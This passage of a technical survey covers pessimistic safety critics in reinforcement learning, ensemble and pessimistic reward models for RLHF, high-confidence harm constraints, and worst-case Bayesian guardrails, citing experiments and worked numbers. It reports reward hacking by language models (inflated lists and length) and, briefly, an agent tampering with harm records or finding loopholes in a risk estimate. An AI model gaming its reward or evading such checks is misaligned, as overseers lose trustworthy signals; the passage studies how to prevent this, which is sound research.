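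The guarantee is also weak at the settings used in the experiments. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × ε, so the overestimate has to be at least 14 times ε to cancel it. The only value of ε that Bharadhwaj and colleagues can assume in advance is 2, which would require an overestimate of 28, but their critic's predictions can't exceed 1. The proof explains why overestimating should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the robots in the experiments stayed below 3%.

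A second theorem implies that a stricter limit slows the agent's learning. A third shows that if the limit tightens in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the rounds of training, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the amount of experience. Four times as much experience would lead to at most about twice as many failures. The limit has to be loosest at the start because the critic can only learn about failures from examples.

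### How the conservative critic performed

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks. A point-like agent and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or, in another task, without pushing it out of bounds, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The limit was 0.03, and they trained each agent with four random seeds. (The caption to the complete results gives the limit as 0.05.)

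The conservative critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better rewards. One of those methods treated disagreement among twenty critics as a sign of danger. Its failure rate also fell to near zero, but much later in training than the conservative critic's. Since early failures are the ones that break real robots, this earlier drop may be the conservative critic's most useful result.

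A stricter limit reduced failures in every task but made the reward rise more slowly. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite often at first, because a new critic's predictions are poor however strongly its designer biases them. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, starting the agents with 1,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe by hand reduced failures for every method, especially the conservative critic.

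Performance was nearly the same with α set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which is surprising because α is supposed to control the overestimate. One possible reason is that α multiplies the difference between the policy and the record, which may have been small because the method keeps successive policies close together. The experiment doesn't show that the strength of the bias is unimportant in general. According to an appendix, if the critic overestimates by far too much, no action passes the check and the agent stops acting altogether. The cap of 100 draws prevents this, but it lets through actions that the check has rejected.

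### When overestimation hides where the danger is

A critic can overestimate danger on average and still guide the policy poorly. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that conservative critics tend to raise predicted costs across whole regions, which makes it harder to distinguish dangerous places from those the agent merely hasn't explored.

The policy learns from differences between the critic's predictions. Suppose three actions have true risks of 1%, 10% and 20%. Adding 30 percentage points to each gives 31%, 40% and 50%, so the policy can still learn which action is safer. If the critic instead multiplies the risks by 20 and caps them at 100%, it predicts 20%, 100% and 100%. The policy then learns nothing from the critic about whether the second or third action is safer, and if the third earns more reward, the policy moves towards it. Overestimating every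 risk by the same amount therefore does little to stop the policy from learning which actions are safer. Overestimation does harm when the predictions flatten out near a cap, or when it makes them vary between actions in ways that don't match the real danger.

Bethell and colleagues tested critics in a task where a car has to reach a goal among 20 hazards. They compared the slope of each critic's predicted cost map with the slope of the true one. The mean squared error was 0.58 for a plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for their own method, the Uncertain Safety Critic. The conservative critic's error varied widely (±1.37). The conservative critic's map was the best at separating hazardous from safe areas, with an error of 0.04 on that measure, compared with 0.09 for the plain critic and 0.08 for theirs.

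They then tested the trained agents, with ten runs per task. The differences were clearest in three tasks. In two of them, a car must press the correct button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. In the third, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah must stay below a speed limit.

| Critic | Button task 1: success, cost | Button task 2: success, cost | HalfCheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
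| None | 90%, 71.4 | 100%, 31.3 | 69.8 |
| Plain | 50%, 0.0 | 0%, 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Conservative | 70%, 7.9 | 80%, 14.1 | 16.0 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 100%, 15.9 | 100%, 13.6 | 0.2 |

The plain critic's zero cost in the button tasks doesn't count as a success, because its agent often failed to reach the button. The conservative critic's agent did more of the task and incurred more cost in doing so. However, a critic trained to overestimate danger can produce a more dangerous agent. In HalfCheetah, the conservative critic's agent had a far higher cost than the plain critic's, and the same was true during training, where the averages were 2.71 and 0.32. Training cost was also higher with the conservative critic in the second button task (6.49 against 4.04) and in a task with a robot arm (3.91 against 3.18).

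These results are only suggestive. The spreads are often larger than the averages. In the first button task, for example, the Uncertain Safety Critic's cost was 15.9 ± 28.4. The conservative critic's seven successes in ten runs are also not very different from ten in ten. If three of the 20 runs were going to fail with either critic, all three would be among the conservative critic's runs about one time in ten by chance. Bethell and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and they rebuilt the conservative critic with a different learning algorithm from the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues used and with graded costs instead of a simple failure signal. Some of its poor performance may come from those changes.

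The Uncertain Safety Critic also exceeded the limit in both button tasks, by a factor of about three. In the first button task, its training cost was 6.02, compared with 9.50 for an agent with no safety mechanism, which is the reported reduction of nearly 40%. The conservative critic's training cost was slightly lower, at 5.57, but the Uncertain Safety Critic was better at finishing the task.

### Putting the bias where the critic is uncertain

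The Uncertain Safety Critic is designed to overestimate danger only where the critic's predictions are uncertain or the predicted cost is high. For each example in a training batch, it computes a number u from how the prediction depends on the network's parameters. u is small if many other examples in the batch depend on the parameters in the same way, and large if the example is unusual. The method weights the conservative part of the training loss by log(1 + u), and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. An example with u = 0.1 and a below-average predicted cost gets a weight of about 0.1, while one with u = 9 and an above-average predicted cost gets about 4.6.

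This can only work if u is large where the critic is wrong. Bethell and colleagues found that the critic's errors rose almost steadily with its estimated uncertainty. The sign of the conservative term is worth checking before rebuilding the method, because the paper's text and formula disagree. The text describes a penalty for making untried actions look safer than the recorded one, but minimizing the printed formula would lower the predicted cost of untried actions.

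With weighting alone, the critic would permanently overestimate the danger of places the agent seldom visits. The method also moves the predictions for the most uncertain examples towards the costs of their nearest neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 0.2, the new target is 0.05. Without this step, the agents still finished every button task, but their costs in the tests rose from 15.9 to 22.2 and from 13.6 to 24.0. The step assumes that similar situations are about equally dangerous, which is least true at the edge of a hazard. Training took up to twice as long as with the other methods.

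Another way to find out where a critic is uncertain is to train several, an *ensemble*, and use the highest prediction of danger. The critics tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the highest prediction there is well above the average, while it stays close to the average where data are plentiful and the critics mostly agree. However, critics trained on the same data can all underestimate the same danger, which makes even the highest prediction too low.

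*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to check actions after training has finished. The agent's parameters are fixed by then, and it adapts to a new task by taking the history of its earlier episodes as input. At each step, the method compares the ensemble's highest prediction of an action's future cost with the remaining cost budget. If the prediction exceeds the budget by x, the method multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x); otherwise, it leaves the weight unchanged.

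Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and three critics predict costs of 2, 2.5 and 4 for a shortcut. The average prediction, 2.8, would fit the budget, but the highest exceeds it by 1, so the shortcut's weight falls to 0.37. If the only alternative fits the budget and the agent would otherwise choose either with equal probability, it takes the shortcut 27% of the time. The agent can therefore still choose an action whose highest predicted cost exceeds the budget. Kwon and colleagues also tried banning such actions outright and found similar results in most tasks.

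The experiments compared the agent with and without this check on five kinds of task. In a simple navigation task in a dark room, the check raised the average return (the total reward in an episode) from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. For a simulated four-legged "ant" running at a speed limit, the return rose by 31% and the cost fell by 74%. In two other navigation tasks, the agent with the check incurred more cost than the agent without it at first, but less from the second or third episode onwards. Cost and reward can improve together because checking the remaining budget also shows the agent when it has enough left to take a risk. These comparisons test the whole check against no check, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from using the highest prediction.

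HalfCheetah was the exception. The cost fell by 81%, from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return fell by 39%. The budgets in this task ranged evenly from 0 to 5, so the agent without the check already had a cost below the average budget of 2.5. The extra caution therefore added a good deal of safety that the designers had not asked for. Kwon and colleagues think the likely cause is that their model predicted the next state less accurately in this task than in the others.

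The argument for concentrated pessimism is strongest when the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out, because it can't discover its mistakes before it is in use. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a generative model on the records and use it to generate more actions. A classifier picks out those that are unsafe or unlike anything in the records, and the predicted cost is raised and the predicted reward lowered for only those actions. They judge the safety of a recorded action by the worst cost that follows within a set number of steps, so the method also catches states that are harmless now but lead to harm later. A designer can also be pessimistic about the environment by taking the worst case over several models of it.

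### Choosing the strength of the bias

The designers of the walking robot should first measure the critic's existing error. In a simulator they can run the current policy for 1,000 episodes, as Gao and colleagues did, and compare the failures with the critic's predictions. If the true failure rate is 3%, they will see about 30 failures, give or take 5, which is precise enough to tell 3% from 1%. If the critic predicts 1%, the first two percentage points they add only correct its underestimate. They should repeat the measurement during training, because the critic's errors change as the policy changes. They should also check states near known hazards and states the robot seldom visits separately, since a critic that is right on average can still greatly underestimate the danger there.

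Next, they can train with several values of α that differ by factors of ten, using several seeds for each, and choose the smallest value that keeps failures below the limit. Two values are too few to extrapolate from. In experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, performance hardly changed over a hundredfold range of α, while in those by Gao and colleagues, a larger constant led to more violations than a smaller one.

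An experiment that tests a biased critic should also test a plain critic with a stricter limit. If the plain critic gives as few failures and as much reward, the biased one is unnecessary. Bharadhwaj, Gao and Bethell and their colleagues leave this question open because their main comparisons give every method the same limit. Kwon and colleagues come closer, because they ran the agent with and without the check at many budgets. Changing the budget alone was no substitute for the check, at least in the dark room. With a budget near 1, the agent with the check earned a cumulative return above 40 there and stayed within the budget, while the agent without it earned less than 10.

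The critic's bias toward overestimating danger should usually shrink as it gets more data. Uncertainty weights and ensembles reduce the bias without further tuning, because states become familiar and the ensemble's critics come to agree. A fixed α doesn't respond directly to how much the critic has learned, so the designers would have to lower it themselves, checking the critic's measured error each time.

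Several signs suggest that the bias is too strong:

- The agent often finds no action that passes the check. It then takes the one that looks least bad, and the threshold has stopped doing anything.
- Many predictions lie close to the critic's maximum, or differ little between actions that the designers know to be safe and dangerous.
- Cost stays far below the limit while reward falls, as in Kwon and colleagues' HalfCheetah task.
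- The count of completed tasks stops rising. In the second button task, the plain critic's agent stopped accumulating successes after about 1,000 episodes, which shows that the same symptom can have other causes.
- Real costs go up when the designers increase the bias.

If an agent's cost is low, its designers should check how often it completes its task before they call it safe. In Bethell and colleagues' tests, the PID Lagrangian agent incurred no cost in either button task, but it never pressed the right button.

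## Training language models on pessimistic reward and harm scores

When a robot falls, its designers can compare the fall with the critic's prediction. A language model's answer rarely has such a clear outcome, so developers often train the model on the scores of a reward model instead. Having learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, the reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts

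probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is about 73%.

As training raises the reward model's score, the language model's answers become less like the ones people compared, and the scores become less accurate. Training then favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. The score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call *reward hacking* or *overoptimization*.

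The same thing happens without any training if a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this on school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy rose to 79.3% as they generated more answers, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it is worse here because the reward model's errors are largest on unusual answers.

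The usual defence is a *KL penalty*, which keeps the language model close to its starting point by subtracting

β × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

from the score. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46 points. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike. A pessimistic reward instead lowers the score mainly where the reward model is unsure, which amounts to overestimating the risk that an answer is worse than it looks.

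### Combining several reward models

As with critics, developers can train an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

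The minimum score from several reward models is safe as long as at least one of them doesn't overestimate the answer. The mean is not pessimistic, since one mistaken high score can still raise it.

Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label the training pairs and judge the results. To imitate disagreement among human annotators, they flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments. They trained five smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, and generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules did not.

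In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. Stopping it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2 and considerably reduced quality. Here, pessimism about particular answers worked better than a stricter limit on every change, a comparison that most of the robot experiments lacked.

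In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues got less encouraging results with real human preferences. They trained 25 reward models for each task, combining five random seeds for pretraining (the initial training on general text) with five for training on preferences. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

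In a summarization task, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's answers 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. Coste and colleagues had used ensembles with the same pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall. Much of the benefit therefore came from the accuracy gained by averaging out errors rather than from pessimism. In the summarization task, however, the pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean when the reward models were smaller. Coste and colleagues saw the clearest advantage for pessimism when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These results suggest that pessimism helps most when the reward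 models are poor.

Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores also requires the scores to be on the same scale. Preference data determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so a reward model could add 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing its predictions. Its score would then almost never be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

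### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five kinds of reward hacking that their ensembles failed to prevent. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble's score, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers instead trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

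All the reward models gave these answers high scores. If ten models each give a bad answer +2, the mean and the minimum are both 2 and the variance is zero, so none of the three rules lowers the score. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls, but far from the training data they can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that an unusual answer is good.

Shared mistakes can also hide reward hacking during evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the trained models with a larger reward model that had learned from the same preferences, and with a separate language model that had not. They found more reward hacking when they used the language model.

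### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of

pessimistic score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the reward models and a smaller β means more pessimism. As β grows, the result approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum.

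Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer +2 and two give it −2, perhaps because only those two have noticed a trick. The mean is 1.2. At β = 1, the formula gives

−log(0.8 × e^−2 + 0.2 × e^2) = −log(1.586) ≈ −0.46.

The formula comes from imagining an opponent who changes the weights on the ten models to minimize the average score plus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new weights are from equal ones. At β = 1, the opponent does best by raising the combined weight of the two low-scoring models from 20% to 93%. This lowers the average to −1.73 and adds a penalty of 1.27, for a total of −0.46.

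This can change which answer scores higher. Suppose all ten models give a second answer 0. The suspicious answer has the higher mean, but the second answer scores higher under the formula at β = 1. If the two answers are equally likely before training, training to the optimum with a KL penalty of 1 makes the suspicious answer 3.3 times as likely as the other when the reward is the mean, and 0.63 times as likely when it is the formula.

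The variance rule matches the formula exactly when the scores follow a normal distribution and λ = 1/(2β). The scores in this example fall into two groups, so the rule is only an approximation:

| β | Formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.5 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a score far below −2, the lowest score any of the models gave. No weighting of the ten scores could produce that result. At β = 1, the rule is less pessimistic than the formula. Scores are likely to split this way when only a few models detect a trick, so the approximation can fail in the cases that matter most.

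Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of the distribution from a few scores. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. A designer could use the variance rule but never let the result fall below the lowest score.

The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which β works best. For simplicity it uses the same β for pessimism and for the KL penalty, though the two could differ. It also derives an optimistic formula, β log E[e^(r/β)], which gives 1.78 in the example at β = 1. Pessimism therefore makes sense because training searches for the reward model's errors, not because of uncertainty alone.

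### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

A designer can also measure how unusual an answer is, which may catch mistakes that every reward model shares. Yu and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%.

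On the harder reasoning tasks, which the second network had not seen in training, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%. But using the penalty alone, which means ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer, gave 22.1%. The reward model was so unreliable on these tasks that using its score made the choice worse. A designer who tests a pessimistic score should therefore also test the penalty by itself.

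In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply a similar penalty during training. They train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences, then penalize answers whose internal representations are far from those of the starting model's answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers appeared as outliers. Developers can also track the share of outliers and stop training when it rises.

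These methods can penalize an answer that is unusual because it is very good. They can also miss a bad answer whose features look ordinary.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into a single reward model. They first train it on preferences in the usual way. Then they repeatedly generate 64 answers to a prompt, find the one with the highest score, and adjust the reward model to minimize

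(score of that answer − score of a reference answer) + β × prediction error on the preference data.

The first term lowers the scores of answers that best-of-n would choose. The second keeps the reward model consistent with people's recorded preferences. The experiments set β, the weight on the prediction error, to 10, so lowering the top answer's score by one point is worthwhile unless it raises the prediction error by more than 0.1. A good answer can keep its high score if the preference data support it.

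They tested the method on summarization with a model of about 1 billion parameters. Another language model judged how often the summaries were better than ones written by people. With best-of-64, the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The results for reinforcement learning depended on the KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate without KL penalty | Win rate with KL penalty |
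|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Pessimistic | 40.8% | 36.0% |

Without a KL penalty, which limits how far the language model can move from its starting point, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one worked well. With the penalty, the ordinary reward model did about as well on this task as the pessimistic one did without it, with best results of 40.2% and 40.8%. Combining the penalty with the pessimistic reward model was worse than using either alone, because both guard against the same errors. Developers who add a pessimistic reward should therefore try weakening the KL penalty.

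The method did better on a second task, writing positive film reviews. The same language model produced the preference labels and scored the reviews, so the researchers could measure the true score directly. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. Training for too long can still make the answers worse. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the pairs into separate subsets and train one language model on each. They give each answer the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. If three models give answer A probabilities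 of 60%, 50% and 5%, and answer B probabilities of 40%, 50% and 95%, the lowest values are 5% for A and 40% for B, which become 11% and 89% after rescaling.

With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this approach beat two other pessimistic methods. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 76.1% of comparisons with its starting version, against 70.7% and 69.7% for the other methods. Two or three subsets were enough. With more, two of the models did worse because each subset contained less data. The proof that the method avoids overoptimization covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers, in which a separate value can be learned for each.

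Caution early in training may not carry over to later stages. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports more reward hacking in a second round of training when the first round had kept the model closer to its starting point. But the study compared only three settings, and some of its measurements don't fit the proposed explanation.

### Inflating the harm constraint

A single score can let helpfulness make up for harm. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, therefore trains a reward model on preferences about helpfulness and a *cost model* on preferences about harm. It then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit.

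Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make this constraint stricter on purpose and add a final test. During training, their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, requires

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and

K = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_n / √n.

B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number of prompts set aside for the final test. The values t_B and t_n come from Student's t-distribution and depend on how much risk of error the developer accepts. For a 10% risk and large samples, both are about 1.28.

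After training, the developer generates answers to the prompts that were set aside and accepts the model only if

average cost + t_n × standard deviation / √n ≤ τ.

The left side is an upper confidence bound on the true average cost. If this bound is above τ, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose B is 128, n is 4,000, τ is 0 and the costs have a standard deviation of 5. K is then about 0.5, so training aims for an average cost of −2.5 or lower. The final test requires only about −0.1.

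The training constraint is so much stricter because of the optimizer's curse. Training checks the model against the same data many times, so a model can meet the limit on that data and still exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The guarantee doesn't depend on these factors because it comes entirely from the final test, which uses an ordinary confidence bound instead of the deliberate overestimate used in training. Factors that are too small cause more models to fail the test, while factors that are too large make the model less helpful than it could be.

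Inflating the constraint differs from lowering τ because it also accounts for the spread of the costs. With K = 0.5, a model with an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets −0.5 and meets a limit of 0, but a model with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 gets 1.5 and exceeds it. As a side effect, the constraint penalizes variation in both directions. Under the update formula with K = 0.5, the constraint discourages reducing an answer's cost further once it is more than about two standard deviations below the average.

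### How the high-confidence method performed

Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF by training three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method produced fewer harmful answers, according to the cost model's scores. When both methods gave safe answers, the reward model scored the answer from their method higher 70.2% of the time for a Llama model and 92.2% of the time for the larger Qwen model.

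These scores come from the same reward and cost models that guided training, so the researchers also had GPT-4o mini compare answers to 100 new prompts:

| Model | Helpfulness: won, tied, lost | Harmlessness: won, tied, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 55, 15, 30 | 46, 25, 29 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57, 14, 29 | 49, 18, 33 |

The advantage in harmlessness is modest. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap as large as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time. The paper describes the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model as similar.

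To test the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times with the smallest model, a limit of 0 and an accepted failure risk of 10%. Every model passed the final test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. But the limit may have been easy to meet, since Safe RLHF also met a limit of 0 in a separate experiment with the Llama model. In that experiment, which ran each setting only once, Safe RLHF also met limits of −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five limits.

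Here too, there is no comparison with a stricter training limit. Safe RLHF might have met the −9 limit if the researchers had trained it with a lower one and then applied the same final test.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which may be wrong about harm. If the cost model gives some harmful answers low scores, training can push the language model towards them. The final test uses the same cost model, so it scores those answers low too. More test prompts would tighten the bound but not reveal the mistake.

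Even a cost of 0 may not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push harmful answers' costs up and harmless answers' costs down. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out and trained only on comparisons, which determine the differences between costs but not where 0 falls. Before choosing τ, a developer should check what costs the model gives to answers that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

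The guarantee also covers only the average harm score. If 90% of answers score −3 and 10% score 17, the average is −1, which meets a limit of 0. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes constraining the whole distribution, so that the trained model is no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given harm score.

It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set, so it doesn't cover people who look for prompts that produce harmful answers. And it applies only to a single run, so the risk of accepting an unsafe model grows if a developer keeps training new models until one passes. If five models are unsafe and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 41%. If no model passes, the developer may go back to the original model, which hasn't passed the test either.

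Human judgements can fill part of this gap. If people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers to new prompts and find none of them harmful, the developer can be 90% confident that fewer than about 0.23% of answers to such prompts are harmful by those people's standards. This check doesn't depend on the cost model, so it can reveal mistakes in the model that training has exploited.

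## Taking the worst case over every plausible model

High-Confidence Safe RLHF relies on a single cost model, and its final test can't detect errors in that model's estimates of harm. A designer who doesn't know which model of the world is right can keep several and act on the one that predicts the most harm.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail of this kind and compare it to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is right. The member who is right may lose a vote, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it always goes by the member who predicts the most harm.

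The guardrail gives each theory, or hypothesis, a weight, which is the probability that it is true given the data so far. It ignores hypotheses with too little weight, takes the highest probability of harm that any of the others gives, and blocks the action if this exceeds a limit. Suppose there are three hypotheses about a proposed action:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
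| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 5% |
| C | 0.01 | 90% |

The weighted average is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0144, or about 1.4%, so a guardrail that uses the average with a limit of 2% allows the action. If the guardrail takes the worst case instead, its decision depends on which hypotheses it includes. With all three, it gets 90% and blocks the action. With only those that have a weight of at least 5%, it gets 5% and still blocks it. If it requires a weight of at least 10%, only A remains, so it gets 0.1% and allows the action.

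Lowering the limit on the average to 1% would also block this action. But the worst case, like an upper confidence bound, can rank actions differently from the average. Suppose all three hypotheses give a second action a 1.44% chance of harm. Both actions then have the same average, but the worst case among A and B blocks only the first. This difference is useful when the designer doesn't trust the weights. If C's weight should have been 0.05 instead of 0.01, with the extra 0.04 taken from A, the first action's average rises to 5% while the second's stays at 1.44%.

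Unlike the average, the worst-case estimate can also jump when a model's weight barely changes. With a 5% cutoff, increasing C's weight from 4.9% to 5.1% would raise the estimated risk from 5% to 90%.

### What the guarantee requires

Bengio and colleagues admit a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. In the example, the ratio of a hypothesis's weight to that total is 1 for A, 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 0.09 for B and 0.01 for C, so α = 0.05 admits A and B.

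The main result assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and had some weight w before any data came in. The data may count against it for a while, but the chance that its weight ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. So if α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true hypothesis, and its estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

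This can require a very small α. If w is 1 in 1,000 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.00005, so a hypothesis with only 1/20,000 of the weight can block an action on its own. The designer also has to know how small w might be, which is hard to judge without knowing which hypothesis is true.

A second result applies when the data are independent draws from an unchanging process. The guardrail can then use the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. Once the true hypothesis has the most weight, any hypothesis with a higher product must give harm at least as high a probability. In the example the products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.009, so the guardrail uses C and blocks the action. The theorem doesn't establish how much data it takes for the true hypothesis to gain the most weight, and an agent's observations are rarely independent,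 because its own actions affect what it sees next.

Both results also assume that the system computes the weights exactly. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting errors as an open problem because an agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

Taking the worst case has an advantage over averaging that more data can't remove. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system *records* harm. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so more data doesn't change their relative weights. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

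### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game. In each round an agent chooses one of ten arms, as on a slot machine, and receives a random reward. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines the average rewards. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent initially gives them equal weight. A game lasts at most 25 rounds.

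With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it seldom blocked anything and the agent often died. With values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better on both deaths and reward and sometimes worse on both. But the game favours the average, because the researchers draw the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent assumes. The reason to use the worst case is that the starting weights may be wrong, and the experiment doesn't test that.

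The researchers also checked how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For large α this happened much more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low.

Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities let the agent die often when the limit was 10%. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of dying within 25 rounds is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The limit on each action therefore has to depend on how many actions there will be.

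### Back towards the average

Bengio and others have since developed the idea into a proposal called Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail that raises a warning if the probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second condition takes the worst case over interpretations of the goals rather than over theories of the world.

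In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) replace the maximum with the predictor's own estimate, which approximates the average over hypotheses. Their guardrail relies on a conservative threshold for caution. The paper reports no experiments. Its main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but the bound depends on two quantities that nobody can compute directly.

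Averaging over models can fail when another system is searching for weaknesses. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an agent that earns reward but pays a KL penalty for departing from a model of a trusted person. Suppose three models of that person have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give a bizarre action probabilities of 0, 0 and 10%. The average is 0.1%, so the penalty is finite and a large enough reward outweighs it. A pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives, which is 0, and this rules out the action however large the reward. The lowest probabilities may sum to less than 1 across all actions, in which case the agent sometimes chooses nothing and asks for help.

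### An agent that defers to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers the worst case in every decision. The agent ranks its models of the world by weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With the weights in the table, the agent keeps A and B at β = 0.95 and all three models at β = 0.995.

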